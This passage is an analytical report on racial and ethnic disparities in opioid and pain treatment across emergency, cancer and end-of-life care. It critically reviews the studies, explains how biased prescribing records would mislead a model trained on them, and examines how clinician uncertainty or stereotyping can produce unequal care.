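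Studies of children with fractures also have conflicting results. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pain Management of Children With Limb Fractures* covered 8,347 fracture cases at one Boston hospital. It found that Black children's odds of receiving an opioid were 0.61 times those of white children after adjusting for pain score, but that Black children were more likely to receive a painkiller of some kind. *Physician self-identified race and opioid prescription practices in upper extremity injuries* found no significant difference between Black and white children in opioid prescriptions across 8,155 visits for broken arms.

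### Has the gap closed?

National survey data suggest that the racial gap in opioid treatment for pain overall has not narrowed. Thompson, Stathi and colleagues (2023), in *Trends in Racial Inequalities in the Administration of Opioid and Non-opioid Pain*, analysed 203,854 visits from 1999 to 2020 and found opioid rates of 40% for white patients and 32% for Black patients, with no meaningful change in the disparity over that period. For 2018 alone, *Racial disparities in opioid administration and prescribing* found that Black patients' odds of receiving an opioid were 45% lower than white patients' after adjustment. Day and colleagues compared the early 2000s with the late 2010s for injuries only. Flint (2025), in *Disparity in pain medication prescribing persists*, a teaching note for emergency doctors, summarises their finding as continued under-prescription to non-white patients. The three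 studies analyse overlapping years of the same survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate sources would be.

Two teams at Epic independently analysed hospital records of 2.4 million pain-related emergency visits by people in their thirties, from January 2022 to February 2024. Black patients received opioids less often than white and Hispanic patients at most levels of pulse and blood pressure. The gaps were smaller for take-home prescriptions. But pulse and blood pressure are poor measures of pain, and the analysis did not separate visits for fractures from visits for backache.

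Jehle, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Equity in the Early Pain Management of Long Bone Fractures*, reach the opposite conclusion for fractures. They pooled the records of 57 American healthcare organisations and matched Black and white patients on age and gender. The table gives the share of each group who received any opioid by the day after the visit.

| Period | Black patients | White patients |
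|---|---|---|
| 2003–2008 | 14.4% | 20.7% |
| 2008–2013 | 19.5% | 24.6% |
| 2013–2018 | 38.8% | 40.1% |
| 2018–2023 | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| 2021–2023 | 45.0% | 44.8% |

The early rates in Jehle's pool look too low. In the national survey, 62% of adults with these fractures received an opioid in the department between 2007 and 2011, roughly two and a half times the rate for white patients in the pool at about the same time. The pool includes children, which may explain some of the difference, but its early records probably also missed many drugs. If hospitals with more Black patients were slower to record drugs electronically, some of the apparent progress reflects better record-keeping. The recent figures are more credible, but they come mostly from academic centres and count a small, late dose the same as a large, early one.

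Hispanic patients still receive opioids less often than white patients in records of this kind. *Analgesia Disparities in Hispanic vs White Patients with Long Bone Fractures* (2026) used data from 64 organisations and found opioid rates of 42.0% for Hispanic and 49.3% for white patients in 2019 to 2024. For a broken thigh bone, which nearly always needs strong pain relief, the rates were 66.7% and 77.7%. This may help explain why Jehle's result differs from Day's, whose non-white group is broader. On the present evidence, the gap between Black and white patients persists for pain in general and may have closed for fractures at large teaching hospitals.

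### What patients wanted and what they got

None of these comparisons accounts for whether the patient wanted an opioid. In a trial of ways to explain opioid risks, run at six emergency departments from 2017 to 2019, researchers asked patients with kidney stones or with back or neck pain which kind of painkiller they preferred. *Racial Disparities in Unmet Pain Treatment Preference, Pain Treatment Satisfaction* (Nguemeni Tiako, Engel-Rebitzer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from the 735 of the trial's 1,301 participants who were followed for three months.

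Among Black participants, 21.8% wanted an opioid but went home without a prescription, compared with 15.0% of white participants. A simple test on the counts (59 of 271 and 51 of 341) gives a P value of about 0.03, so the difference is probably real but not firmly established. Both percentages are of all participants, including those who did not want an opioid, so they depend on how often patients wanted the drug as well as how often doctors withheld it.

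Three months later, participants answered a 17-item questionnaire about opioid misuse. Scores of 9 or more were more common among participants whose doctors had not met their preference (32.8%, against 17.3% of the rest) and among Black participants (30.2%, against 12.3% of white participants). UCLA Health's press release, *Black emergency department patients less likely to be treated with opioids*, describes the later misuse as a result of not receiving the prescription.

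The trial cannot support that causal claim, because it did not assign opioids at random. Doctors might have refused opioids to patients who already seemed likely to misuse them, although adjusting for a risk questionnaire left the results much the same. The misuse score also includes emotional problems and poor response to medication, so a patient whose back still hurts could score higher without misusing anything. It is also unclear whether the harm was confined to Black participants, as Nguemeni Tiako and colleagues conclude. When they let the association vary by race alone, the extra increase for Black participants was 2.4 points, with an interval from −3.4 to 8.3. The extra increase became significant (5.5 points) only in a model that also included satisfaction with treatment, where it applies to patients who rated their satisfaction at zero.

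### Were white patients overprescribed?

Doctors may have given white patients too many opioids. Pletcher and colleagues found that the share of pain visits at which doctors prescribed an opioid rose from 23% in 1993 to 37% in 2005, and the overdose epidemic in those years at first affected mostly white people. *Race, Adolescent Socioeconomic Status, and Lifetime Non-Medical Use of Prescription Painkillers* describes unequal prescribing as one of the most plausible reasons why white Americans misused painkillers more. Some journalists went further and argued that doctors' wariness had protected Black patients.

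Thompson and Stathi (2023), in *White patients are more likely than Black patients to be prescribed opioids*, object that overdose rates have traditionally been lower among Black people. This is a good reply to a doctor who withholds opioids because he thinks Black patients run a higher risk of addiction, but it tends to support the claim that fewer prescriptions kept the overdose rate low. Nguemeni Tiako and colleagues answer that claim better, arguing that it relies on prescription data and ignores opioids from other sources. Overdose deaths among Black Americans later rose above those among white Americans.

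Recent evidence that opioids do little for some kinds of acute pain is another reason not to treat white patients' prescriptions as the standard. The Week's *Are opioids doing more harm than good for acute pain?* (2026) reports research in which opioid pills gave only a small, short-lived benefit for acute muscle and bone injuries. In children, they were not meaningfully better than a placebo and caused more side effects. Thompson and Stathi say that opioids typically relieve moderate to severe short-term pain better than the alternatives. Both may be right, because the new findings concern pills, while severe fracture pain often calls for an injection. Singhal and colleagues add that a single dose in the emergency department contributes very little to the opioid epidemic.

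So the overprescription argument is strongest for pills to take home and weak for injections given in the emergency department. It does not apply to the Atlanta result, where the difference was between some painkiller and none. HealthDay's *Inadequate Pain Meds in ER for Patients With Long Bone Fx* describes a study of 218 fracture patients, most of them white, in which 36% received no medication although their pain averaged 6.9 out of 10. White patients can therefore be undertreated for some injuries and overprescribed opioids for others.

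### Training a model on either group's prescriptions

If two groups of patients have the same needs, a gap in prescribing proves that their labels follow different rules, but it does not identify the correct rule. For example, 100 Black and 100 white patients might have the same mix of injuries, with 60 in each group needing an opioid. Doctors might give one to 75 of the white patients (55 who need it and 20 who don't) and to 45 of the Black patients (40 who need it and 5 who don't).

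For every 100 new patients, a model that learned the white patients' prescriptions perfectly would recommend an unnecessary opioid for 20 and miss 5 who needed one. A model that learned the Black patients' prescriptions perfectly would recommend 5 unnecessary opioids and miss 20 patients. Each would make 25 mistakes but look faultless when tested on other records from the group it learned from. The records contain the prescribing rates, 75 and 45 per 100, but not the 60 per 100 who needed an opioid, so a developer could not tell from the rates which model recommended opioids too often, which too rarely, or whether both were wrong.

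The treatment a model learns to recommend from medical records also depends on the prescribing habits of the time. MD Newsline reports that the share of American adults' emergency visits ending with an opioid prescription fell from 12.2% in 2017–2018 to 8.1% in 2019–2020. A model trained on the earlier records would have recommended take-home opioids about one and a half times as often as doctors prescribed them two years later.

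Training one model on both groups can also cause problems when a developer turns its scores into decisions. In Pletcher's data, 52% of white patients and 39% of Black patients in severe pain received opioids. A model trained on these data that uses only severity and race would score every white patient in severe pain 0.52 and every Black patient 0.39. If the hospital recommends opioids above 0.50, all the white patients qualify and none of the Black patients do, so a gap of 13 percentage points becomes 100. If the developer removes race and three-quarters of the patients are white, everyone in severe pain scores 0.49 and no one qualifies.

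## Unequal treatment of cancer pain and pain near the end of life

Emergency department records list the opioids patients received, but they don't show which patients needed one. Researchers who study cancer pain have a better reference point, because guidelines set out which drugs doctors should offer for a given amount of pain. In *Study Finds Disparities in Access to Opioids for Cancer Pain*, an article from the US National Cancer Institute, Ben-Ari quotes the oncologist Andrea Enzinger as saying that every guideline makes opioids the treatment of choice for moderate to severe pain from cancer or its treatment.

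Doctors also have less reason to limit opioids in advanced cancer. Long-term use carries risks of dependence and overdose, but Barrios, Thomas and colleagues (2026) point out in the review *Evolving Paradigms in Cancer Pain Management* that the patient's comfort takes priority over those risks in advanced disease. The argument that white patients received too many opioids is therefore much weaker here than it was for take-home pills after a sprain. If two groups of dying patients get different treatment for the same pain, researchers can usually tell which group was undertreated.

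### How researchers score adequacy

The usual measure of whether pain is treated adequately is the pain management index. It follows the World Health Organization's "ladder" for cancer pain, which goes from non-opioid drugs to weak opioids to strong ones. Researchers give each patient one score for pain and another for the strongest painkiller prescribed.

| Points | Patient's rating of their worst pain | Strongest painkiller prescribed |
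|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 1 to 4 | Non-opioid, such as paracetamol |
| 2 | 5 or 6 | Weak opioid, such as codeine |
| 3 | 7 to 10 | Strong opioid, such as morphine |

They then subtract the pain points from the drug points, and a score below zero counts as undertreatment. A patient who rates her pain at 8 and takes only ibuprofen scores 1 − 3 = −2. If her doctor prescribes morphine, she scores 3 − 3 = 0, which counts as adequate even if the dose is too small and she still rates her pain at 8.

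The index uses the patient's own rating of her pain, so a doctor who underestimates that pain cannot make her treatment look adequate. This makes the index a better label than the prescription alone. But if the patient plays down her pain and answers 5, codeine counts as adequate, so the under-reporting described earlier can hide undertreatment.

The index is also crude in ways unrelated to race. Pain scores at most 3 points, so every patient on a strong opioid counts as adequately treated, including those who take far more than they need. A patient who rates their pain at 2 and doesn't want any painkillers counts as undertreated.

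### Undertreatment in cancer clinics

Cleeland, Gonin and colleagues (1994), in *Pain and its treatment in outpatients with metastatic cancer*, surveyed 1,308 outpatients at 54 treatment centres and assessed their pain medication against the World Health Organization's guidelines. Of the 597 patients with pain and complete records, 42% were inadequately treated. Patients at centres that mainly treated minorities were three times as likely to be inadequately treated. Inadequate treatment was also more likely when the physician disagreed with the patient about how bad the pain was (odds ratio 2.3).

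A comparison between centres cannot separate the effect of a patient's race from other differences between clinics. Cleeland's group therefore followed up in 1997 with a study of 281 minority outpatients whose cancer had spread or come back. Of these patients, 35% received drugs that met the guidelines, compared with 50% of other patients (P < 0.001). Hispanic patients in particular reported less pain relief. Half of the comparison group also received drugs that did not meet the guidelines, so equal treatment would still have left many patients in pain.

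The largest study to use the index came from MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Houston. It enrolled patients with breast, prostate, bowel and lung cancer at 38 institutions between 2006 and 2008. Among the 2,026 patients who had pain or took painkillers, 51% of minority patients and 29% of non-Hispanic white patients were undertreated according to the index. After adjustment for patients' general condition, disease stage and type of clinic, minority patients still had about twice the odds of undertreatment (95% confidence interval roughly 1.4 to 2.7).

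At institutions with many minority patients, 49% of all patients were undertreated, compared with 28% elsewhere. White patients also did worse at these institutions. The researchers suggest that some of these clinics may have had poorer access to opioids. They did not collect data on income or insurance, so the adjusted figure may partly reflect either.

The study's counts also imply that at least a quarter of the "undertreated" patients rated their pain at 4 or below and took nothing for it. Some of them may have been content with that. If minority patients more often preferred to go without drugs for mild pain, this would explain part of the gap, but the index doesn't record patients' preferences.

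Undertreatment may have fallen more since 1994 than Cleeland, the senior author of the later study, suggested. He described progress as limited, with only about a 10% reduction. The 1994 survey covered only patients whose cancer had spread, and 42% of them were undertreated. In the later study, 25% of such patients were undertreated (224 of 897), although the two studies may not have counted patients in quite the same way.

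Research on other kinds of pain has also found unequal treatment. *Time to take stock* (2012), a meta-analysis led by the palliative care researcher Salimah Meghani, pooled American studies from 1989 to 2011. For pain that did not come from injury or surgery, Black patients' odds of getting an opioid were 0.66 times those of white patients (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.75), and Hispanic patients' odds were 0.70 times those of white patients (0.64 to 0.77). For pain from injury or surgery, the gap remained for Black patients but was not statistically significant for Hispanic patients.

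The gap for Black patients was also consistent across care settings, study quality and years of data collection, so a few weak studies are unlikely to have produced it. But the meta-analysis mostly measures who received a drug, which can show a disparity. Only studies that check treatment against pain scores and a guideline can show that the treatment was inadequate.

### Opioids in the last weeks of life

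Enzinger's 2023 study is far larger than any of the clinic surveys. It covered 318,549 people over 65 on Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, who died of cancers with a poor prognosis between 2007 and 2019. Her team counted the opioid prescriptions patients filled in the 30 days before they died or entered a hospice, which provides comfort care to people close to death. Over those years the share of patients who filled at least one fell from about 42% to 33%, as Ben-Ari reports, while American regulators and doctors were reacting to the overdose epidemic.

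Black patients were 4.3 percentage points less likely than white patients to fill any opioid prescription, and Hispanic patients were 3.6 points less likely. At the rates of those years, roughly one in ten patients who would have filled an opioid prescription if they had been white did not. Black patients' daily doses were also lower, by about one 5 mg tablet of oxycodone. The gaps were widest for Black men.

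Poverty does not seem to explain this, since adjusting for income, neighbourhood deprivation and rural residence left the gaps as they were. Oncology Nursing News' *During End-of-Life Cancer Care, Patients of Color Less Likely To Receive Opioid* gives a sharper comparison. Black patients who were not poor enough for Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes, were 13.1 points less likely to fill an opioid prescription than white patients who were. (White patients on Medicaid may have had more long-standing pain from other illnesses, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of race.)

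Urine drug testing also rose tenfold among these dying patients, and Black patients were 0.5 percentage points more likely to be tested. Harvard Gazette's *Study finds ‘startling’ inequities in end-of-life opioid treatment* explains that the relevant American guideline suggests considering such tests but does not state how often to do them or whether to exempt people who are dying, so individual clinicians decide. The difference is small, but unequal testing would leave more findings of drug use in Black patients' records even if use were equal, because only patients who are tested can have a positive result on file.

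Similar gaps exist in England, where patients don't need insurance to see a doctor. Chukwusa, Law-Clucas and colleagues (2025), in *Ethnic disparities in opioid prescribing for cancer pain*, studied the general practice records of 232,329 adults with cancer who died between 2011 and 2021. In the last three months of life, Black patients received opioid prescriptions at 0.91 times the rate of white patients (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 0.95), and South Asian patients at 0.93 times (0.89 to 0.97).

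The English gaps were wider when measured by the total amount of opioid instead of the number of prescriptions, at 0.83 for Black patients and 0.69 for South Asian patients. Black patients were about as likely as white patients to get weak opioids but less likely to get strong ones. Black and South Asian patients also made repeated emergency visits more often, but Chukwusa and colleagues could not tell whether uncontrolled pain was the reason.

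Some studies find no gap. *A scoping review on the relationship between race/ethnicity and the receipt of supportive medicines during cancer treatment* describes a study by Check and colleagues that found no difference in opioid use between Black and white women with advanced breast cancer. That sample had only 883 patients, 15% of them Black, according to *Does ethnicity affect pain management for people with advanced disease?*, so it could easily have missed a difference as small as Enzinger's. The scoping review also covers a trial in hospices, where Booker and colleagues found no racial difference in whether patients' painkillers were appropriate. Pain management is central to hospice work, which may leave less room for unequal treatment.

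### Gaps that depend on the cancer and the treatment

The most recent American data come from a study presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. It used the records of more than 100,000 patients with breast, prostate or pancreatic cancer at community clinics between January 2021 and June 2025. *Racial Gaps in Cancer Pain Management Persist in Community Care* (AJMC, 2026), a managed-care journal's interview with the lead author, Ila Sruti, gives the main figures.

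In breast cancer, white patients waited a median of 65 days for their first pain medication and Black patients 80 days. Strong opioids went to 35% of white, 32% of Black and 28% of Asian patients. In prostate cancer, the gap was between Asian patients and the other groups. Asian patients waited 86 days, compared with 50 for white patients. Strong opioids went to 28% of Asian, 50% of white and 54% of Black patients. In pancreatic cancer, treatment was similar for all groups.

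One explanation for the pancreatic result is that doctors expect this cancer to hurt, so they need less persuading that a patient is in pain. Pain varies much more in breast and prostate cancer, and many patients have none for years, so more depends on the doctor's judgement. The same pattern could arise without bias if racial groups differed in how advanced their breast or prostate cancer was but not in how advanced their pancreatic cancer was.

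Sruti calls the study descriptive and recommends multivariable analysis as a next step, so the figures are not adjusted for stage, age or how much pain patients had. In a different cohort of older Americans, described below, 14.6% of Black patients and 12.5% of white patients had stage IV cancer at diagnosis. If the same was true in Sruti's clinics, Black women with breast cancer would be expected to have needed painkillers sooner, and the 15-day delay understates the problem.

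*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pharmacologic and Non‐Pharmacologic Pain Management* (Bhattacharyya, Elsaid and colleagues, 2026) followed 300,048 Medicare patients for 90 days after a cancer diagnosis between 2007 and 2016. Black patients were only 4% less likely than white patients to receive any pain treatment. Opioid use was lower among Asian patients but not among Black patients. Every minority group received lower doses than white patients. First opioid prescriptions averaged the equivalent of 46.8 mg of morphine a day for white patients and 40.7 mg for Asian and Pacific Islander patients, the lowest average of any group. Supplies for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients lasted less than a day longer than those for white patients.

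The wide gaps were in care without drugs, such as physiotherapy, acupuncture and nerve blocks. Black patients were 35% less likely than white patients to receive this care, and Hispanic patients were 31% less likely. A developer who used opioid prescriptions from these claims as a proxy for pain would see almost no difference between Black and white patients, but one who used physiotherapy would conclude that Black patients had far less pain.

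The small gap in drug treatment is compatible with Enzinger's results because Bhattacharyya and colleagues left out patients who died within 90 days of diagnosis and those who had already been treated for pain. These are among the patients most likely to need strong opioids, and Enzinger studied people at the very end of life.

### Access to palliative care

Palliative care relieves pain and other symptoms in serious illness, and patients can have it alongside cancer treatment. In *Palliative Care Specialist Use Among Medicare Decedents Who Had Poor-Prognosis Cancers*, Chua, Huskamp and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million deaths and found that the share of patients who saw a palliative specialist in their last year of life rose from 29.8% in 2018 to 37.2% in 2023.

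The largest gaps that Chua and colleagues describe are by place of residence and age. In 2023, patients living outside metropolitan areas were 13.3 percentage points less likely to see a specialist than those inside them, and patients aged 90 or over were 16.3 points less likely than those in their late sixties. The gap for low-income patients was 2.8 points. Race is not among the characteristics they link to less use.

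Racial gaps appear in blood cancers and in stroke. *The Influence of Social Determinants of Health on Treatment Delivery and Outcomes*, a review of acute leukaemia, reports that Hispanic patients with one form of the disease had 0.73 times the odds of receiving palliative care that white patients had (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.90). It also reports that Black patients with blood cancers have fewer palliative consultations and die in hospital more often.

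Asghar, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide Analysis of Palliative Care Utilization Among Ischemic Stroke Hospitalizations*, found odds ratios for receiving palliative care of 0.71 for Black and 0.73 for Hispanic patients in American hospitals from 2016 to 2022, after adjusting for stroke severity. By contrast, *End-of-Life Care for Older Adults With Dementia by Race and Ethnicity* found no evidence of a racial difference in palliative counselling at office and outpatient visits.

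None of these studies measured referral directly. Asghar and colleagues identified palliative care by a billing code that, in validation studies, caught at most 80% of the patients who had received it. If hospitals with more Black patients used the code less carefully, some of the gap would come from errors in the label. Asghar and colleagues also cite research in which Black and Hispanic patients were less likely to complete a first palliative visit. In billing data, a patient who accepted a referral but could not get to the appointment looks the same as one whose doctor never offered it.

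### What claims and prescription records leave out

The large studies cover more patients but lack the pain scores that made cancer pain a good test. Neither Medicare claims nor the English records contained these scores, so researchers cannot calculate the pain management index from them. Two-thirds of Enzinger's patients in 2019 filled no opioid prescription before death or hospice, and researchers cannot tell from the data how many of them were in pain. Even a database with pain scores would miss any pain that staff never recorded, as the Atlanta fracture notes may have done.

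American and English records also describe different events. Medicare claims show the prescriptions that patients collected. The English records show the prescriptions that general practitioners issued, whether or not patients collected them, and leave out most drugs supplied by hospitals and hospices. Black and South Asian patients in England used hospitals more in their last months, so hospitals may have supplied some of the opioids missing from their records.

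Pharmacy claims can show a racial gap in opioid treatment even when doctors prescribe equally. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white patients are in severe pain, and doctors prescribe an opioid to 80 in each group. If 90% of those white patients and 75% of those Black patients collect it, the claims will show 72 white and 60 Black patients with opioids. A model that uses filled prescriptions to identify severe pain will then miss 40 Black patients and 28 white ones. Claims can also hide unequal prescribing if the group that receives fewer prescriptions fills a larger share of them.

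Patients fail to collect opioids for several reasons. Pharmacies in mostly non-white neighbourhoods tend to stock fewer of them, Ben-Ari notes, and some patients fear opioids and take as little as they can. Insurers may refuse to pay, especially for long-acting versions. Researchers know little about how these reasons vary by race. *Racial Differences in Adherence to Prescribed Analgesia in Cancer Patients* (2017) was written because nobody had yet reviewed the evidence on whether patients of different races take the painkillers they are prescribed.

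When a patient turns down an opioid, the missing prescription correctly records the patient's choice, but it is an inaccurate label for the patient's pain.

### Do standard protocols narrow the gap?

If unequal treatment comes from leaving too much to individual judgement, fixed protocols should reduce it. Barrios and colleagues write that some large registry analyses suggest gaps in opioid prescribing may narrow once clinics adopt standard protocols, but they cite none of them. The idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in cancer care.

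Written guidelines alone have not ended unequal treatment. The World Health Organization's ladder already existed when Cleeland's group did its surveys, and minority patients were still more often undertreated in 2006 to 2008. A more detailed protocol, "universal precautions" for long-term opioid treatment, requires the same risk assessment and follow-up for every patient. *Urine Drug Testing Among Long-term Opioid Prescribed Patients* notes that racial gaps in prescribing persist despite these precautions. That is weak evidence against protocols, because the gaps may come from clinicians who do not follow the precautions.

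In Booker's hospice trial, Black patients received appropriate painkillers as often as white patients but were less likely to have an order for bowel treatment. Opioids cause constipation, so patients who take them routinely need a laxative as well.

Measuring pain systematically does not guarantee better treatment. *Opioid Use at End-Of-Life Among Nova Scotia Patients With Cancer* cites research finding that opioid prescribing for elderly patients did not change after Ontario began province-wide symptom screening of cancer patients. The result is not broken down by race, so prescribing could have shifted between racial groups while the total stayed the same.

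Trials that teach patients about pain cannot settle whether clinicians' racial bias leads to unequal pain treatment. *Pain education for underserved minority cancer patients* (2004) randomly assigned 97 African American and Hispanic outpatients to receive either a video and booklet on pain or similar material on nutrition. The trial included no white patients, so it could not measure a racial gap, and it did not change the doctors' prescribing rules.

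Whether a protocol helps probably depends on whose pain rating triggers it. If staff must offer a strong opioid whenever the nurse estimates severe pain, a nurse who underestimates Black patients' pain will trigger the protocol too rarely for them, even if staff always follow it. A rule based on the patient's own rating avoids this, provided staff record the rating as given. To test such a rule fairly, researchers could introduce it at some clinics before others and compare the share of each race's patients who are undertreated at the two groups of clinics.

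## How much of the treatment gap comes from clinicians' bias

Nobody has measured what share of the racial gap in pain treatment comes from clinicians' bias. Black and white patients in the United States often go to different hospitals, carry different insurance and accept different treatments, and any of these can produce a gap even if every doctor ignores race. Doctors may also treat patients unequally because they dislike some of them, rely on a stereotype, or understand some patients' accounts less well. Existing methods can rule out several of these explanations, but no method rules out all of them at once.

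Clinician bias, as defined earlier, does not require prejudice, and a well-meaning doctor can show it.

### How a doctor without prejudice can treat equal patients unequally

Balsa and McGuire (2003) model three ways a meeting between doctor and patient can lead to unequal care. The first is prejudice, which makes a doctor less willing to deal with minority patients, so the doctor in effect requires a larger expected benefit before treating them. The other two, clinical uncertainty and stereotyping, can occur without hostility.

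Under uncertainty, a doctor starts with an expectation based on similar patients and adjusts it after hearing this patient's account. The clearer she finds the account, the further she moves. If the account equals the truth plus random error, and both follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, her best estimate of the patient's pain is

estimate = *m* + *k*(*s* − *m*),

where *m* is the average pain among such patients, *s* is the pain that the account conveys, and *k* is the account's reliability, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).

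Suppose average pain is 5 out of 10, and a white doctor follows white patients' accounts well (*k* = 0.8) and Black patients' accounts less well (*k* = 0.5). A white patient and a Black patient both convey an 8. She estimates the white patient's pain at 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.4 and the Black patient's at 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. If she gives opioids above 7, only the white patient gets them, although she believes the two groups have equal pain on average and wants the best for both.

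The same doctor would overestimate a Black patient's mild pain. If a white patient and a Black patient both convey a 2, she estimates 2.6 for the white patient and 3.5 for the Black patient. Uncertainty can therefore lead to more treatment as well as less. The National Academies' *Assessing Potential Sources of Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Care*, a chapter of the 2002 report *Unequal Treatment*, gives the example of a psychiatrist deciding whether to hospitalise someone after a suicide attempt. Without clear evidence that the danger has passed, the safe choice is to admit, so the psychiatrist more often admits patients he understands less well.

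Doctors may also expect a disease to be more common in one race than in another. Suppose 20% of white patients and 10% of Black patients with some complaint have a certain disease, and a symptom appears in 80% of people with the disease and 20% of those without it. By Bayes' rule, a white patient with the symptom has a 50% chance of having the disease (0.16 / 0.32) and a Black patient has a 31% chance (0.08 / 0.26). A doctor who treats patients only when the chance is above 40% treats only the white patient. Balsa, McGuire and Meredith (2005) regard this as very different from prejudice, because the doctor is doing her best with the information she has. Even so, a Black patient who has the disease goes without treatment that an otherwise identical white patient would get.

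Stereotypes can be self-fulfilling. A doctor who expects Black patients not to follow a treatment may put less effort into explaining it. The patients then benefit less from it and give it up sooner, which confirms the doctor's belief. The National Academies cite a game-theory model by Balsa and McGuire in which two identical groups of patients end up in different positions this way, even though everyone acts rationally.

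Patients' preferences are hard to treat as a separate explanation. Balsa and McGuire (2001) note that patients whose doctors understand them less well benefit less from treatment, and may reasonably ask for less of it. There is some evidence that doctors communicate differently with Black and white patients. *Explaining Racial Disparities in Amputation Rates* quotes research in which physicians dominated the conversation 23% more with African American patients than with white ones, and were 33% less patient-centred. Preferences can also change with the doctor. J-PAL's *Matching Provider Race to Increase Take-up of Preventive Health Services* describes an experiment in which Black men accepted more preventive care, especially invasive tests, when the doctor was Black.

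Testing these models on real records is difficult. Balsa, McGuire and Meredith examined white doctors' diagnoses of high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The results for depression suggested some miscommunication with Black patients. Diagnoses of the other two diseases followed how common each was among similar patients, which the researchers took as evidence that doctors rely on prior expectations. But doctors can measure blood pressure and blood sugar, while the researchers had only patients' answers to questionnaires, so the link with prevalence may only reflect test results that the doctors could see.

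### Comparisons within one health system or insurer

Researchers can remove the effect of differences between hospitals by comparing Black and white patients who use the same ones. One team did this for 310 health systems (networks of hospitals and clinics under common ownership or management), using Medicare claims from 2016 and 2017 for patients aged 18 to 64. Over a year, 50.2% of Black patients and 52.2% of white patients filled an opioid prescription. Black patients' average annual dose was 36% lower, equivalent to 5,190 mg of morphine compared with 8,082 mg for white patients. White patients' average dose was higher in 91% of the systems, and at least 15% higher in 75%.

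The gap appears within nine out of ten health systems, so it cannot come only from Black patients using worse systems. But a system can contain many clinics, and Black and white patients in the same system may see different doctors. Claims data also don't include pain scores. The comparison doesn't establish the right dose either. White patients averaged 22 mg of morphine a day, even counting the nearly half who filled no prescription, so some may have been taking too much.

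*Opioid utilization after orthopaedic trauma hospitalization among Medicaid-insured adults* held insurance constant by looking only at patients on Medicaid. In the month after leaving hospital, Black patients' odds of filling an opioid prescription were 13% lower than white patients', and Hispanic patients' odds were 28% lower. Differences in insurance cannot explain this, but differences in pharmacies or in patients' wishes could. The national gap in emergency departments also remains after adjustment for insurance, age and region, and Thompson and Stathi write that its cause is unknown.

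*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Prescribing of Pain Medication* analysed 77,748 pain-related visits to doctors' offices from 1999 to 2019 and found that 15.6% of Black patients and 14.5% of white patients received an opioid, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is some evidence that doctors are not equally biased everywhere. The uncertainty model could explain why, since an office doctor often knows the patient, while an emergency doctor has a few minutes with a stranger. But Black patients in those offices may have been in more pain, in which case similar rates would hide unequal treatment.

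Which groups receive the most opioids also varies by setting. *Racial Disparities in Opioid Prescriptions at Discharge* (Rambachan, 2021) found that Black patients left hospital with 15.7 days of opioids and white patients with 17.8, and that Asian patients were the most likely to receive a prescription. In community cancer clinics, however, Asian patients with breast or prostate cancer were the least likely to get strong opioids. A fixed dislike of minority patients would not predict this reversal.

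### When adjustment hides the bias

Researchers usually adjust for severity before they attribute a gap to race. This adjustment works badly if the measure of severity is a clinician's judgement. Take the invented hospital from the first section, where nurses record severe pain for 60 of the 100 Black patients and 80 of the 100 white patients who are truly in severe pain. Suppose the doctors follow the nurses' entries and ignore race, giving opioids to 90% of patients recorded as having severe pain and 10% of the rest.

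| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| In severe pain | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded as severe by the nurse | 60 | 80 |
| Opioids given to patients recorded as severe | 54 | 72 |
| Opioids given to the others | 4 | 2 |
| All opioids given | 58 | 74 |

The gap is 16 percentage points. It vanishes if an analyst compares only patients with the same recorded severity, because the rates are then 90% for both races or 10% for both, depending on the level. The analyst would report that race made no difference after adjustment for severity, although race is the only reason the 16 extra Black patients went without treatment. Adjusting for the patients' own pain scores would have shown the gap, as long as patients of both races reported their pain the same way.

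Other entries in a record can cause the same problem. Doctors tested dying Black cancer patients for drugs slightly more often than white ones, so adjusting for recorded drug use could make unequal prescribing look justified.

Leaving a variable out, or measuring it crudely, causes the opposite error. If Black patients at a hospital arrive with milder fractures and the records note only "fracture", giving the same treatment for equally severe fractures will look like bias. A researcher has to decide which variables describe the patient and which describe the clinician's opinion, and many describe both.

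### The heart-catheter experiment

Vignette experiments avoid that choice because the researchers set the clinical facts themselves. In *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999) showed each of 720 primary care physicians a video of one actor describing chest pain. There were eight actors, one for each combination of race, sex and age (55 or 70). They wore identical gowns and followed the same scripts, and the patients they played had the same insurance and occupation within each age group. After receiving a positive result from the patient's heart stress test, each physician estimated the chance of coronary disease and decided whether to refer the patient for catheterisation.

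The physicians referred 90.6% of white patients and 84.7% of Black patients. Schulman and colleagues reported this as an odds ratio of 0.6. The odds of referral were about 5.5 to 1 for Black patients (84.7 / 15.3) and 9.6 to 1 for white patients (90.6 / 9.4), a ratio of roughly 0.6. Black patients were 7% less likely to be referred (84.7 / 90.6 = 0.93), but newspapers and television widely reported that they were "40% less likely".

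Dartmouth Medicine's *Race in cardiac care* tells how three Dartmouth researchers, Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch, exposed the mistake a few months later. The journal's editors then took responsibility for the media's overinterpretation and wrote that the evidence of racism and sexism in the study "was overstated". Schulman and two co-authors agreed that risk ratios would have been more appropriate, according to the National Academies. (The 7% figure can mislead in the other direction, because physicians failed to refer Black patients 1.6 times as often, 15.3% against 9.4%. The plainest summary is a gap of 5.9 percentage points.)

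The Dartmouth researchers also showed that the gap was confined to Black women, who were referred 78.8% of the time, compared with 90.6% each for white men, Black men and white women. Much of that shortfall came from one actress, who played the older Black woman. Because only one actor played each combination of race, sex and age, the experiment cannot separate the effect of her race from the effect of her manner on screen. The test for whether race mattered more for women than for men fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.06).

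The experiment still offers evidence about what might cause a referral gap. After the stress test, physicians' estimates of the chance of disease barely differed by race (87.4% for white patients and 86.2% for Black patients), and Schulman and colleagues found the referral gap even after adjusting for those estimates. If the gap for Black women is real, different expectations about who has heart disease do not explain it. Prejudice or a stereotype about something else, such as who would cope with the procedure, would be a better explanation.

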